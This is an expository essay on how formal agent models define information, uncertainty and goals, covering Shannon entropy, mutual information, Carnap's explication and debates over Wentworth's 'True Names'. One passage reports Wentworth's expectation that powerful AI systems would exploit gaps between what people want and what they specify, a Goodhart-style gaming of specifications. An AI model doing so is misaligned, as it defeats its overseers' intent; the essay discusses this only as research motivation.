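# How definitions of intelligence, information and agency are fixed for formal models of agents

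## What has to be defined before an agent can be modelled?

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program, an animal or a firm. Most of the vocabulary for such models comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure uncertainty and communication, and from decision theory, which studies which option someone with given beliefs and preferences should take. A younger field, agent foundations, studies what goals, beliefs and agency are in mathematical terms. These fields use everyday words such as "information", "goal" and "intelligence". Researchers must replace each word with an exact quantity before they can prove theorems about it, and there is usually more than one candidate.

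### The agent and its environment

In the standard model the agent sends actions to an environment, which is whatever receives those actions and returns observations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the history up to step t as

h_t = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, a_{t−1}, x_t)

where each x is an observation and each a an action. A policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of every possible next action after every possible history. The model places no condition on how the agent works inside. A lookup table, a neural network and a person pressing buttons all qualify, so long as something fixes the chances of the next action.

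For example, a thermostat might have a sensor that returns one of three readings: cold, warm or hot. If the heater is on, the room moves up one level by the next reading, and if it is off, the room moves down one, but the room can't go above hot or below cold. An ordinary thermostat heats only when the reading is cold, so its policy depends only on the last entry in the history. Starting from cold, the history runs cold, on, warm, off, cold, on, warm, and so on.

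Nothing defined so far gives the agent a goal. Reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and feedback) usually adds one through a reward, a number that comes with each observation and rates the agent's situation. Suppose the reward is 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot. A utility function is more general. It assigns numbers to whole outcomes, and the expected value of those numbers ranks the agent's options. The sum of the rewards is one possible utility function. A landlord who worries only about frozen pipes might instead count the readings above cold. Here is how three policies score over ten readings, starting from cold.

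| Policy | Total reward | Readings above cold |
|---|---|---|
| Heat only when cold | 5.0 | 5 |
| Heat unless hot | 6.2 | 9 |
| Always heat | 3.4 | 9 |

The ordinary thermostat earns more total reward than the heater that never switches off, but does worse on the landlord's count, although neither device has changed. Changing the environment has just as large an effect. Levine imagines wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner, so that a drop in temperature triggers more cooling. In the toy room, the same policy would then stay at cold for all ten readings and earn nothing. A score depends on the policy, the environment and the utility function, so it makes little sense to quote it for the policy alone.

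A modeller also has to define how long to count rewards. Suppose one agent collects 0.9 at every step, while another averages 0.2 per step for 80 steps as it tries things out, then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second has 936. Theorists often handle this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42. Discounting makes the comparison definite, but the modeller still has to choose γ.

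Levine's version of the model adds a hidden state, which the agent cannot observe directly. For the thermostat, this is the actual air temperature in the room rather than the sensor's reading. A trajectory τ records the hidden states, observations and actions, and Levine's utility function u(τ) takes the whole trajectory as input. If someone wraps a warm hand around the sensor while the room stays cold, a reward computed from readings goes up, but a utility function on trajectories can assign this case a different value from one in which the room is actually warm.

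To plan, the agent needs a world-model, which specifies which states produce which observations and how actions change the state. The world-model and a policy π together give each trajectory a probability Q_π(τ), and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, Σ Q_π(τ) u(τ). The world-model may be false. In Levine's example, a delivery drone with the correct goal sets a pizza down in highway traffic because its map labels the highway as the destination.

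### Uncertainty, information and complexity

Once there is a hidden state, a theorist needs a number for how uncertain the agent is about it and another for how much a reading helps. Entropy is the standard answer to the first need. For a random variable X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The surprise of outcome x is −log₂ p(x) bits, and entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits, but tails is rare, so the average is 0.469 bits.

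Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, describes a system X with 8 equally likely states and a system Y with 4. Their entropies are 3 bits and 2 bits, so the pair would have 5 bits if the systems were independent. If both are always odd or both always even, however, learning that X is in state 5 rules out two of Y's four states, and one more yes-or-no question identifies Y's state. The pair then has 4 bits of entropy, and the mutual information is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit. The formula is symmetric, so Y is exactly as informative about X as X is about Y.

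Now suppose the thermostat has a bad sensor. The room is cold or warm with equal probability, and the sensor reports the wrong state 10% of the time. Information theorists call this a binary channel with a 10% error rate. The room and the reading each have 1 bit of entropy. Their joint entropy is 1.469 bits, because once the room's state is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the sensor erred. The reading therefore carries 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the room, so a 10% error rate loses almost half the information. The amount also depends on the room. If the room is cold 90% of the time, the same sensor's reading carries about 0.21 bits, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

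Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the cost of a wrong belief. If outcomes really follow distribution r and an observer believes s, then

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log₂ (r(z) / s(z))

is the observer's average surprise in excess of what someone with correct beliefs would have. It is never negative, and it is zero only when r and s are the same. An observer who takes a fair coin for the 90% coin pays 0.737 extra bits per toss. One who takes the 90% coin for a fair one pays 0.531 (the same figure as the sensor's, since both equal 1 − 0.469). The two mistakes have different prices, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. And if s gives probability zero to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite. Levine points out that the training of a language model works on this quantity: it lowers the model's average surprise at human text, which is the entropy of human writing,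 a constant outside the model's control, plus a divergence.

All of these formulas need a probability distribution. Kolmogorov complexity does without one and applies to a single object:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program prints it. Most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

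Entropy and complexity are close for long random records. A list of 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin will typically have a complexity of about 469 bits, plus some overhead that depends on the reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a fixed interpreter, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant, whatever the string. A constant of a thousand bits is negligible for a trillion-bit string, but it could dominate K for a twenty-bit string. This is a concern in agent theory, where measures such as universal intelligence use K to weight each environment.

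### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that questions of the form "Is entropy the right definition of uncertainty?" or "Is K the right definition of complexity?" were badly put. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum) that serves a theory better. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) sets out the procedure. The theorist first clarifies the old concept informally, by separating its senses and listing clear examples and non-examples, and then states explicit rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the target theory.

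Carnap gave four criteria for judging the result. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact, fruitful (meaning that many general laws or theorems can feature it), and simple. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that he ranked simplicity below the rest. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and they trade off against each other. His stock example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, but zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes them. *Piscis* is less similar to the everyday concept but more fruitful, because many more general statements are true of the animals it covers.

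A definition can do well on some criteria and still be useless. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This is exact, since a stopwatch can measure it, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence. Yudkowsky's example, a new word "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair, fails on fruitfulness. If the two traits occur together no more often than chance and predict nothing else about a person, the word doesn't shorten messages or support inferences.

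That example also suggests a partial repair to Carnap's account. He measured a concept's fruitfulness by the number of general statements it figures in but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never explained how to count them. This is a problem because a single law has endless trivial variants. Mutual information between properties is at least a definite number, but it only helps with concepts that group observable things, and "probability" is not such a concept.

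Carnap cared most about the case of probability. He found that rival definers often criticised one another's explicata while starting from different explicanda. Some started from the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which he named probability₁, and others from the long-run relative frequency of an event, which he named probability₂. No single definition could have satisfied both camps. "This coin is probably biased" uses probability₁, and "it lands heads on 90% of tosses" uses probability₂.

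Carnap also had to separate two senses of "confirm". Evidence might confirm a hypothesis by making it probable, say above 50%, or by making it more probable than before. A test result that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense, while a result that lowers it from 99% to 95% leaves it confirmed only in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that a handful of plausible assumptions about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the paradox disappears once one notices that some of the assumptions concern the first sense and some the second. Carnap later admitted that he had mixed the two senses in parts of his first edition.

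Because the old concept is inexact, there is no fact for the new one to match exactly. Chen quotes Carnap's view that asking whether an explication is right or wrong "makes no good sense". One can instead ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another proposal for the purpose at hand. Two explications of one word can both be worth keeping. The choice of definition is still constrained, since a proposal can do badly on all four criteria, but a proof about an explicatum is never by itself a proof about the everyday concept.

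Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that this method changes the subject, because someone puzzled by an ordinary concept gets a theorem about a different one. Carnap replied that such puzzles mostly come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so stating the problem more precisely is often the only solution there is. He added that exact language grew gradually out of ordinary language, with no sharp line between them. His reply seems fair for "fish". It is weaker when people use the exact quantity to answer the original question, for example when they treat a score on a formal measure as showing how intelligent something is. Somebody then has to justify the step from the exact concept (the explicatum) back to the ordinary one (the explicandum), and Strawson was right that the exact definition can't supply that argument.

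### Three ways to fix a definition

Carnap's criteria are more helpful for comparing candidate definitions than for finding them. In practice, theorists settle on a formal definition by deriving it from axioms, by proving that it governs a particular task, or by proposing it and looking for counterexamples.

The best-known derivation from axioms is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. As Levine states the axioms, any two lotteries are comparable, preferences contain no cycles, small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion does not change the preference between them. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some function u on outcomes.

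The theorem also provides a way to find u. Suppose a householder prefers warm to hot and hot to cold. Set u(warm) = 1 and u(cold) = 0, then look for the gamble between warm and cold that the householder likes exactly as much as a hot room for certain. If that gamble gives warm with probability 0.3, then u(hot) = 0.3. Only the zero point and the unit are open to choice, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. (The theorem does not license adding such numbers up over ten readings, as the table above does with its rewards. That takes a further assumption about how the householder values sequences.)

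A result obtained this way is only as secure as the axioms. Levine defends the axiom against cyclic preferences by arguing that a person who has them will pay for trade after trade around the cycle and end up poorer, but that argument doesn't support the other three axioms. Stated conditions also don't always single out one answer. W. V. Quine's example was the ordered pair. Mathematicians require only that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this condition, but so do other constructions, and the choice between them is only a matter of convenience.

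Entropy is an example of the second approach, in which a definition is justified by a task. Yudkowsky introduces it as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a system's state. With four states of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, asking about the likeliest state first takes 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy. For some systems, the average approaches the entropy only if the questions cover several outcomes at once. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469, but learning the result of a single toss takes one whole question. For two tosses, the best sequence of questions begins with "Were both heads?", which gets a yes 81% of the time, and averages 1.29 questions, or 0.645 per toss. Larger batches bring the average per toss as close to 0.469 as one likes, but never below it. People can accept this result without sharing an intuition about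 uncertainty. However, it justifies the definition only for this task. A person who wants to know whether a message is true, or worth paying for, has no reason yet to care how many questions it replaces.

When a word has neither agreed axioms nor an agreed task, people propose a definition and test it on cases. The International Astronomical Union did this for "planet" in 2006, after astronomers had found several new bodies that resembled the nine accepted planets. Its definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine, only Pluto failed to meet these conditions, and the Union kept the definition and stopped classifying Pluto as a planet.

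Agent theorists are often in the same position. Suppose someone proposes that a device has a goal if it restores some condition after a disturbance. A thermostat passes this test when a window blows open, but fails when an electrician rewires it to the air conditioner. Levine concludes that it pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. One theorist might respond by tightening the definition to require success under changes of mechanism too. Another might reject the rewiring as an unfair test, and much of the dispute over whether a thermostat is an agent depends on that choice. A definition that has survived every case so far also has weaker support than one backed by a uniqueness theorem, because two rival definitions can agree on every case anyone has tried and disagree on the next.

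## Does Shannon's measure capture what people mean by information?

Entropy is unusual among formal definitions because it has support from both a set of axioms that nothing else satisfies and a task whose limits it determines. Shannon supplied both in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). On the first page, he left out what messages mean because it makes no difference to the engineering problem. An engineer has to build a telephone line before anyone knows which message it will carry, so the line must cope with every message that someone might select. Shannon's quantity therefore measures how wide the choice of messages is. Whether it also measures information in the everyday sense depends a good deal on which everyday sense one has in mind.

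### From three axioms to the logarithm

Shannon wanted a function H(p₁, …, pₙ) for how uncertain someone is about which of n events will happen, when they know only the probabilities. He required three properties. H should change continuously with the probabilities. When all n events are equally likely, H should increase with n. And if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the original H should be the weighted sum of the values for the separate choices. This last property now usually goes by the name of grouping. In Shannon's example, three events have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can first toss a fair coin to decide whether the first event happens and, if it does not, choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. So

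H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3),

where the factor of ½ is there because the second choice comes up only half the time. In bits, this is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459.

The proof relies mainly on grouping. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of n equally likely events. Choosing among eight things amounts to choosing between two things three times, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(s^m) = m·A(s). The logarithm has this property. To see that nothing else fits, set A(2) = 1 and consider A(3). Ten successive three-way choices have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible outcomes, which is between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. More outcomes mean more uncertainty, so 10·A(3) is between 15 and 16, and A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6. A hundred three-way choices narrow this to between 1.58 and 1.59. As the number of choices grows, the bounds close in on log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. The same argument works for any n, so A(n) = K log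 n, where K sets the unit.

The uncertainty of events with unequal probabilities can be calculated from that of equally likely ones. Suppose three of six raffle tickets are marked with the first event, two with the second and one with the third. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Someone who learns the event but not the ticket still has an average uncertainty of ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 = 1.126 bits about the ticket. By grouping, the uncertainty of the event is the difference, which is again 1.459 bits. The same calculation with symbols instead of numbers gives −Σ p log p, and continuity extends the formula to irrational probabilities.

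A theorist who finds grouping too strong might require only that the uncertainties of independent events add up. Other measures then qualify, including min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the largest probability. Suppose Alice uses the word "password" as her password half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,024 others, while Bob picks at random from 16. Alice's choice has 6 bits of entropy and Bob's has 4, but Alice's has only 1 bit of min-entropy and Bob's has 4. A thief with a single guess has a 1 in 2 chance of getting into Alice's account and a 1 in 16 chance of getting into Bob's, so min-entropy, unlike entropy, correctly ranks Alice's password as the easier one for this thief to guess.

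Shannon wrote that the theorem and the axioms it assumes are "in no way necessary for the present theory", and that the real justification of his definitions would come from their implications.

### What a noisy channel can carry

The implications Shannon had in mind concern communication, and the main one for mutual information is a theorem about noise. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and noise flips one in a hundred. Shannon calculated how much information gets through by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about each digit, which is 0.081 bits, or 81 bits per second. This leaves 919 bits per second. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. If noise made half the digits wrong, that method would give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin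 for each digit. Shannon also proved that an observer who saw both ends of the line could correct nearly all the errors by sending the receiver 81 bits per second over a second, noiseless line, and that any lower rate would be too little.

The 919 bits are the mutual information between the channel's input and output. The largest value of this quantity, over all ways of choosing the inputs, is the channel's capacity C. Shannon's coding theorem concerns a source that produces H bits per second. If H is at most C, some code can transmit the source's output with as few errors as one likes. If H is greater than C, every code leaves the receiver with at least H − C bits per second of uncertainty.

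The first half is surprising because repetition, the obvious way to fight noise, slows transmission so much. The thermostat's sensor, treated as a channel, has a 10% error rate. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8%, at a third of the speed. Sending it five times cuts the rate to 0.86%, at a fifth of the speed. Reducing the error rate to zero this way would reduce the speed to zero too. But the channel's capacity is 0.531 bits per use, so with a good code a million uses can carry 530,000 digits with hardly any errors.

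Shannon proved this by picking codes at random. After a long block of T digits, a receiver typically has about 2^(T·H(X|Y)) inputs that could have produced what arrived, where H(X|Y) is the remaining uncertainty per digit. Suppose the sender uses only 2^(TR) of the roughly 2^(T·H(X)) typical inputs, chosen at random. Then the expected number of wrong candidates is about 2^(T(R−I)), where I is the mutual information per digit. When R is below I, this number shrinks towards zero as T grows. Random codes therefore do well on average, and at least one code must do as well as the average. Shannon acknowledged that the proof does not show how to build such a code, but he gave one exact example, which he credited to Richard Hamming. In it, noise either leaves a block of seven digits unchanged or flips exactly one of them, with all eight cases equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits per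 block, so the capacity is 4 bits for every 7 digits. Hamming's code reaches this capacity with four message digits and three check digits, and the results of the three checks give the position of the wrong digit in binary.

The theorem applies to long blocks and a sender who can choose a code. A thermostat has neither, since nobody encodes the room's temperature before the sensor reads it. The result about the second line does carry over. A list of 1,000 independent room states, each cold or warm with equal probability, takes 1,000 bits to send, but someone who already has the sensor's readings needs only about 469 more bits. The mutual information is the saving of about 531 bits. Whether the thermostat gains anything from those saved bits depends on its rewards, which do not appear in the formula.

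### Correlation and the leaking radio

The correlation coefficient is an older statistical measure of how closely two quantities go together. It is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². X and XY (which is X³) both have mean zero, so the correlation is zero, even though X determines Y. Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which gives it an entropy of 0.918 bits. Learning X removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 0.918 bits.

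Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the best line in this example is flat. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, that is, when every function of X has zero correlation with every function of Y. Here X² and Y have a correlation of 1.

Correlation also depends on the numbers used as labels. Renaming the state −1 as 2 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.87, but the mutual information stays at 0.918 bits. It is usually an advantage that mutual information doesn't depend on labels, but it is a drawback when the sizes of the numbers matter. For a random whole number from 1 to 10, learning whether it is odd and learning whether it is above 5 both provide 1 bit. The second fact is far more helpful for estimating the number, because it cuts the expected squared error from 8.25 to 2, while the first only cuts it to 8.

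In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, draws a much broader lesson from this contrast. He imagines engineers whose secure equipment leaks a radio signal. They arrange for the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary later recovers the secrets from fourth-order statistics (roughly, averages of products of four values, whereas correlation uses products of two). If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information, no analysis of the radio signal would have helped the adversary. Likewise, if X is the secret and Y is the leak in the small example above, an eavesdropper who sees Y can guess X correctly two times in three instead of one in three, despite the zero correlation.

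Wentworth treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a proxy stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In a story he tells, planners rewarded a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got lumps of steel. Wentworth thinks mutual information refutes the common conclusion that every measure fails under enough pressure. He calls a formulation that keeps working under heavy optimisation the "True Name" of a concept. He wants True Names for goals, optimisation and abstraction because he expects powerful AI systems to exploit any gap between what people want and what they specify.

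The radio example relies on the theorem that I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function g, so processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about X. Every attack on the leaked signal is a function of that signal, perhaps with extra randomness, so if the signal has zero mutual information with X, every attack fails.

In the radio example, independence defeats the adversary, so any measure that is zero exactly when two variables are independent would have served the engineers equally well. Many measures meet that condition, but they disagree about how much dependence there is between variables that aren't independent. The example is therefore evidence that independence is the True Name of "leaks nothing", but not that Shannon's bits are the True Name of "how much". For that, Wentworth has a different argument, that a concept's intuitive requirements should work like a set of equations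 with one solution. Requiring a measure to be 0 for independent variables and 1 for identical ones isn't enough to settle the choice, because the squared correlation of X and Y and the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y both qualify. Requiring it to count the bits that Y saves in describing X does leave almost no choice, but this brings the argument back to Shannon's task of sending descriptions in as few bits as possible.

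### Can anyone find a True Name, and does every concept have one?

Several readers replied to Wentworth that no one can confirm that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins are each tossed three times and both come up heads, heads, tails, an estimate from those tosses alone puts their mutual information at 0.918 bits. Physical parts that interact at all are also very unlikely to be exactly independent, because their influences on each other would have to cancel perfectly.

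Wentworth answered that Goodhart's law is about proxies that go badly wrong somewhere, and that small errors are harmless. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility for every option, then the option that maximises the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the winner by ε and underrate the true best by ε. Mutual information has a similar property, since a small leak helps an adversary only slightly. If a device leaks at most 0.0001 bits about a secret fair coin toss, no adversary can guess the toss correctly more than about 50.6% of the time. But this holds only if the 0.0001 bits cover everything the adversary ever sees. If the device leaks that much about the same toss a million times, with fresh noise each time, a majority vote over the outputs can reveal the toss almost with certainty.

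His main critic was not satisfied, because a finite sample from a device whose workings are unknown does not establish an approximate bound either. Wentworth compared the problem to infinite loops. No procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, yet programmers routinely write software that they know will halt. Similarly, engineers can argue from a device's design that it leaks very little, without estimating anything from samples. The critic replied that nobody has such complete knowledge of a physical object. Both seem to be right, but about different questions. The critic has shown that engineers can't be sure their device meets the standard, which is a serious problem for them, but has not shown that the standard is wrong.

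Another reader objects that an adversary might recover a secret key by combining the leaked radio signal with the device's electricity use, even though each is independent of the key. Zero mutual information with each signal separately therefore does not protect the key. The remedy is to require zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken jointly. The formula then works, but only if someone has listed the right variables, which no definition of information can do for them. Mutual information can also overstate a leak, because a cryptographic hash can leave it almost intact while making it useless to anyone with limited computing power.

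People disagree more deeply about whether most concepts have True Names at all. Wentworth's evidence is past successes such as temperature, force, probability and continuity, which were all vague intuitions until somebody found the right mathematics. He argues that a concept looks messy until you find its formulation, so the mess is only weak evidence that there isn't one. One reader complained that this makes the claim hard to test, because any failure can be put down to not having found the right concepts yet. Wentworth's answer was that repeated failure by able people with strong incentives would count against the claim, which is a fair but slow test.

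Sometimes it can be proved that no consistent definition fits a concept. A reader gave the example of voting theory, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, so there is no consistent ranking for "what the group wants" to refer to. He still saw a point in searching, and suggested that people looking for the True Name of one thing often find an excellent formulation of something slightly different, which then deserves a new name. This is roughly what Carnap meant by explication, and it fits Shannon's case rather well. Shannon's quantity is robust, but calling it "information" has caused confusion ever since.

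### Knowledge and the computer's case

Alex Flint, another researcher in agent foundations, tried to define knowledge as mutual information and then argued against the definition. He wanted a purely physical way to check whether knowledge is accumulating in a given region of a closed system, without assuming in advance which parts of the system are computers or minds. The natural proposal is to run the system many times, estimate the probabilities of its configurations, and see whether the mutual information between the region and its surroundings increases.

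The proposal handles the easy case of a computer with a camera, placed in a shipping container and programmed to find a certain object and store its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer and the object rises, regardless of how the computer represents locations. But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's metal case, where each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. In principle these traces also carry a great deal of information about where the object was, so by the proposed definition the case would know the location as well as the computer does.

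Flint's next example concerns self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to map its own processor is surely learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself equals its entropy, so the computer's mutual information with itself is the same before and after the mapping. A rock's mutual information with itself is also the maximum possible, which would make the rock a perfect map of itself. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since it also has to be accessible and useful. His example seems to cast doubt on whether it is even necessary, because the computer's knowledge increases while the mutual information doesn't. One reader sensibly suggested measuring the mutual information between the computer's memory and the rest of the computer, which does increase, so whether mutual information increases with knowledge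 here depends on where one draws the boundary.

Other replies tried to defend mutual information against the example of the computer's metal case. One was that slightly coarser measurement would erase the traces on the metal but not the record in memory. Another was that unknown light from elsewhere acts as noise, so an observer who is uncertain about it can infer little from the traces. Both replies reduce the problem but don't remove it, because noise lowers the mutual information without necessarily bringing it to zero, and a theorist who relies on coarser measurement has to say how coarse, presumably based on what some user of the information could detect.

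A bolder reply defended the simple definition, proposing that theorists accept that the case "knows" where the object is in a thin sense and then build richer notions on top. In the same thin sense, a screw has a primitive kind of know-how because it fits threaded holes of the right size. The reply then defined information as accessible relative to a goal if it improves the object's ability to achieve that goal, so the location is accessible to the computer and not to the case. Flint liked the approach but asked what a goal is in physical terms. His own approach faces the same question, because he puts usefulness into the definition of knowledge, while his critic adds it one step later, and both need an account of goals to distinguish the computer from its case. The thin definition is a simpler foundation, but Flint wanted to find out whether some system really understands a phenomenon, and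 a definition that applies equally to the computer and its case is not much use for that until usefulness is added.

### Meaning, truth and survival

People have complained that Shannon's theory leaves out meaning almost since it was published. The mathematician Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, accepted that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information, but added that the engineering theory might still be relevant to questions of meaning. In the fuller text, *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver separated the problem of transmitting symbols accurately from those of conveying the intended meaning and affecting what the receiver does. Philosophers and physicists have since proposed several measures aimed at the last two problems.

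In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made the first serious attempt to measure the information in what a sentence means, based on how many possible situations the sentence rules out. For example, a tiny language with three yes-or-no facts (the room is cold, the heater is on, the window is open) allows eight situations. "The room is cold" rules out four of them. If all eight are weighted equally, the sentence's content is the share it rules out, 1/2, and its information in bits is −log₂ of the share it leaves open, which is 1. "The room is cold and the heater is on" has a content of 3/4 and carries 2 bits. So even this one theory has two measures that behave differently, since the bits of the two halves add up to the bits of the whole but the contents don't.

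A sentence that is true in every situation rules out nothing and scores zero, which seems right. A contradiction rules out every situation, so its content is 1, the maximum, and its information in bits is infinite. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, arguing that a contradiction says too much to be true. Their defence is consistent, because they had explicated what a sentence excludes and never claimed to measure what a listener learns. Anyone who wants to measure what a listener learns therefore has a reason to look for another definition.

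In a 1981 book, Fred Dretske tied information to knowledge through a strict condition. A signal carries the information that the room is cold only if the probability that the room is cold is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 without the signal. In the example with Y = X², the signal Y = 0 carries the information that X is 0, while Y = 1 carries only the information that X is not 0. The thermostat's sensor is right only 90% of the time, so it never carries the information that the room is cold, even though it has mutual information with the room.

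Dretske had a good reason for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 90%. If 90% were enough, a signal could carry the information that one thing is so and the information that another is so without carrying the information that both are, because two independent facts that are each 90% likely have only an 81% chance of both being true. But hardly any real instrument reaches certainty, so Dretske treated some conditions, such as the sensor's working properly, as fixed background against which the probability is 1. Whether a signal carries information then depends on which possibilities of error one is entitled to ignore, and sceptics and engineers will disagree about that.

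Luciano Floridi dealt with the contradiction by making truth part of the definition. For a true sentence, let v be the share of situations it leaves open. Its informativeness is 1 − v², so in the small language above a true report that the room is cold scores 0.75, and one that adds that the heater is on scores about 0.94. A tautology has v = 1 and scores zero. Floridi places contradictions at the opposite end of the scale, at v = −1, so they also score zero. This avoids the awkward result, but he designed the scale to do so. Calculating his measure also requires knowing which situation is the actual one, so a receiver who is wondering whether to believe a message can't calculate how informative it is. Shannon's and Carnap's quantities need only probabilities or a list of possibilities.

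Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) define semantic information without reference to sentences, as the part of a physical system's correlation with its environment that helps the system go on existing. To test for it, they take the joint probabilities of system and environment, scramble the correlation between the two while leaving the statistics of each unchanged, run the dynamics forward, and see how much worse the system does. They measure how well it does by how low the entropy of its own states remains, because an organism keeps to a narrow range of states only while it is alive. The amount of semantic information is the least correlation that lets the system do as well as it did originally.

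Suppose an animal has buried food in one of four equally likely places and remembers which. Its memory holds 2 bits about where the food is, and traces in its fur hold 3 bits about last week's weather. If the animal has time to dig only once, scrambling the memory cuts its chance of eating from 1 to 1/4, and scrambling the traces changes nothing. The animal has 5 bits of mutual information with its surroundings, but only the 2 bits in its memory are semantic.

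This definition correctly excludes the traces on Flint's computer case, because the case lasts just as long when they are scrambled. But the computer also lasts just as long with the wrong location in memory, since nothing in the shipping container threatens it. Its record of the object therefore has no semantic information either, even though that record was the clear example of knowledge. The definition suits organisms whose survival depends on what they know. It gives strange results for anything with another purpose, such as a parent who knows where a child is trapped and dies in the rescue as a result. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can replace survival with another measure of success, but then someone has to choose that measure, and the definition no longer comes from physics alone.

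### Information shared among three variables

Apart from the question of meaning, Shannon's quantities do not extend smoothly from two variables to more. Suppose two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. A and B are each independent of C, so each has zero mutual information with it. But together they determine C, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with C. The attack with the radio signal and the electricity meter has the same structure, as does the one-time pad, in which A is a message, B a random key and C the coded text.

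At least three standard measures of how much information the three variables share generalise mutual information, and all of them equal it when there are only two variables. Co-information is I(A;B) − I(A;B|C), the mutual information between two of the variables minus their mutual information once the third is known. Total correlation is the sum of the three separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of the uncertainties each variable has left once the other two are known. The table compares the exclusive-or with three copies of a single coin.

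| Measure, in bits | Exclusive-or | Three copies of one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Co-information | −1 | 1 |
| Total correlation | 1 | 2 |
| Dual total correlation | 2 | 1 |

Total correlation is higher for the copies and dual total correlation is higher for the exclusive-or, so which variables count as more strongly related depends on the measure. Co-information is negative for the exclusive-or, because A and B are independent but become dependent once C is known. It therefore can't be an amount of anything the three variables have in common.

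Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. All of the 1 bit is synergistic in the exclusive-or and redundant with three copies of a coin, which in both cases matches what most people would say.

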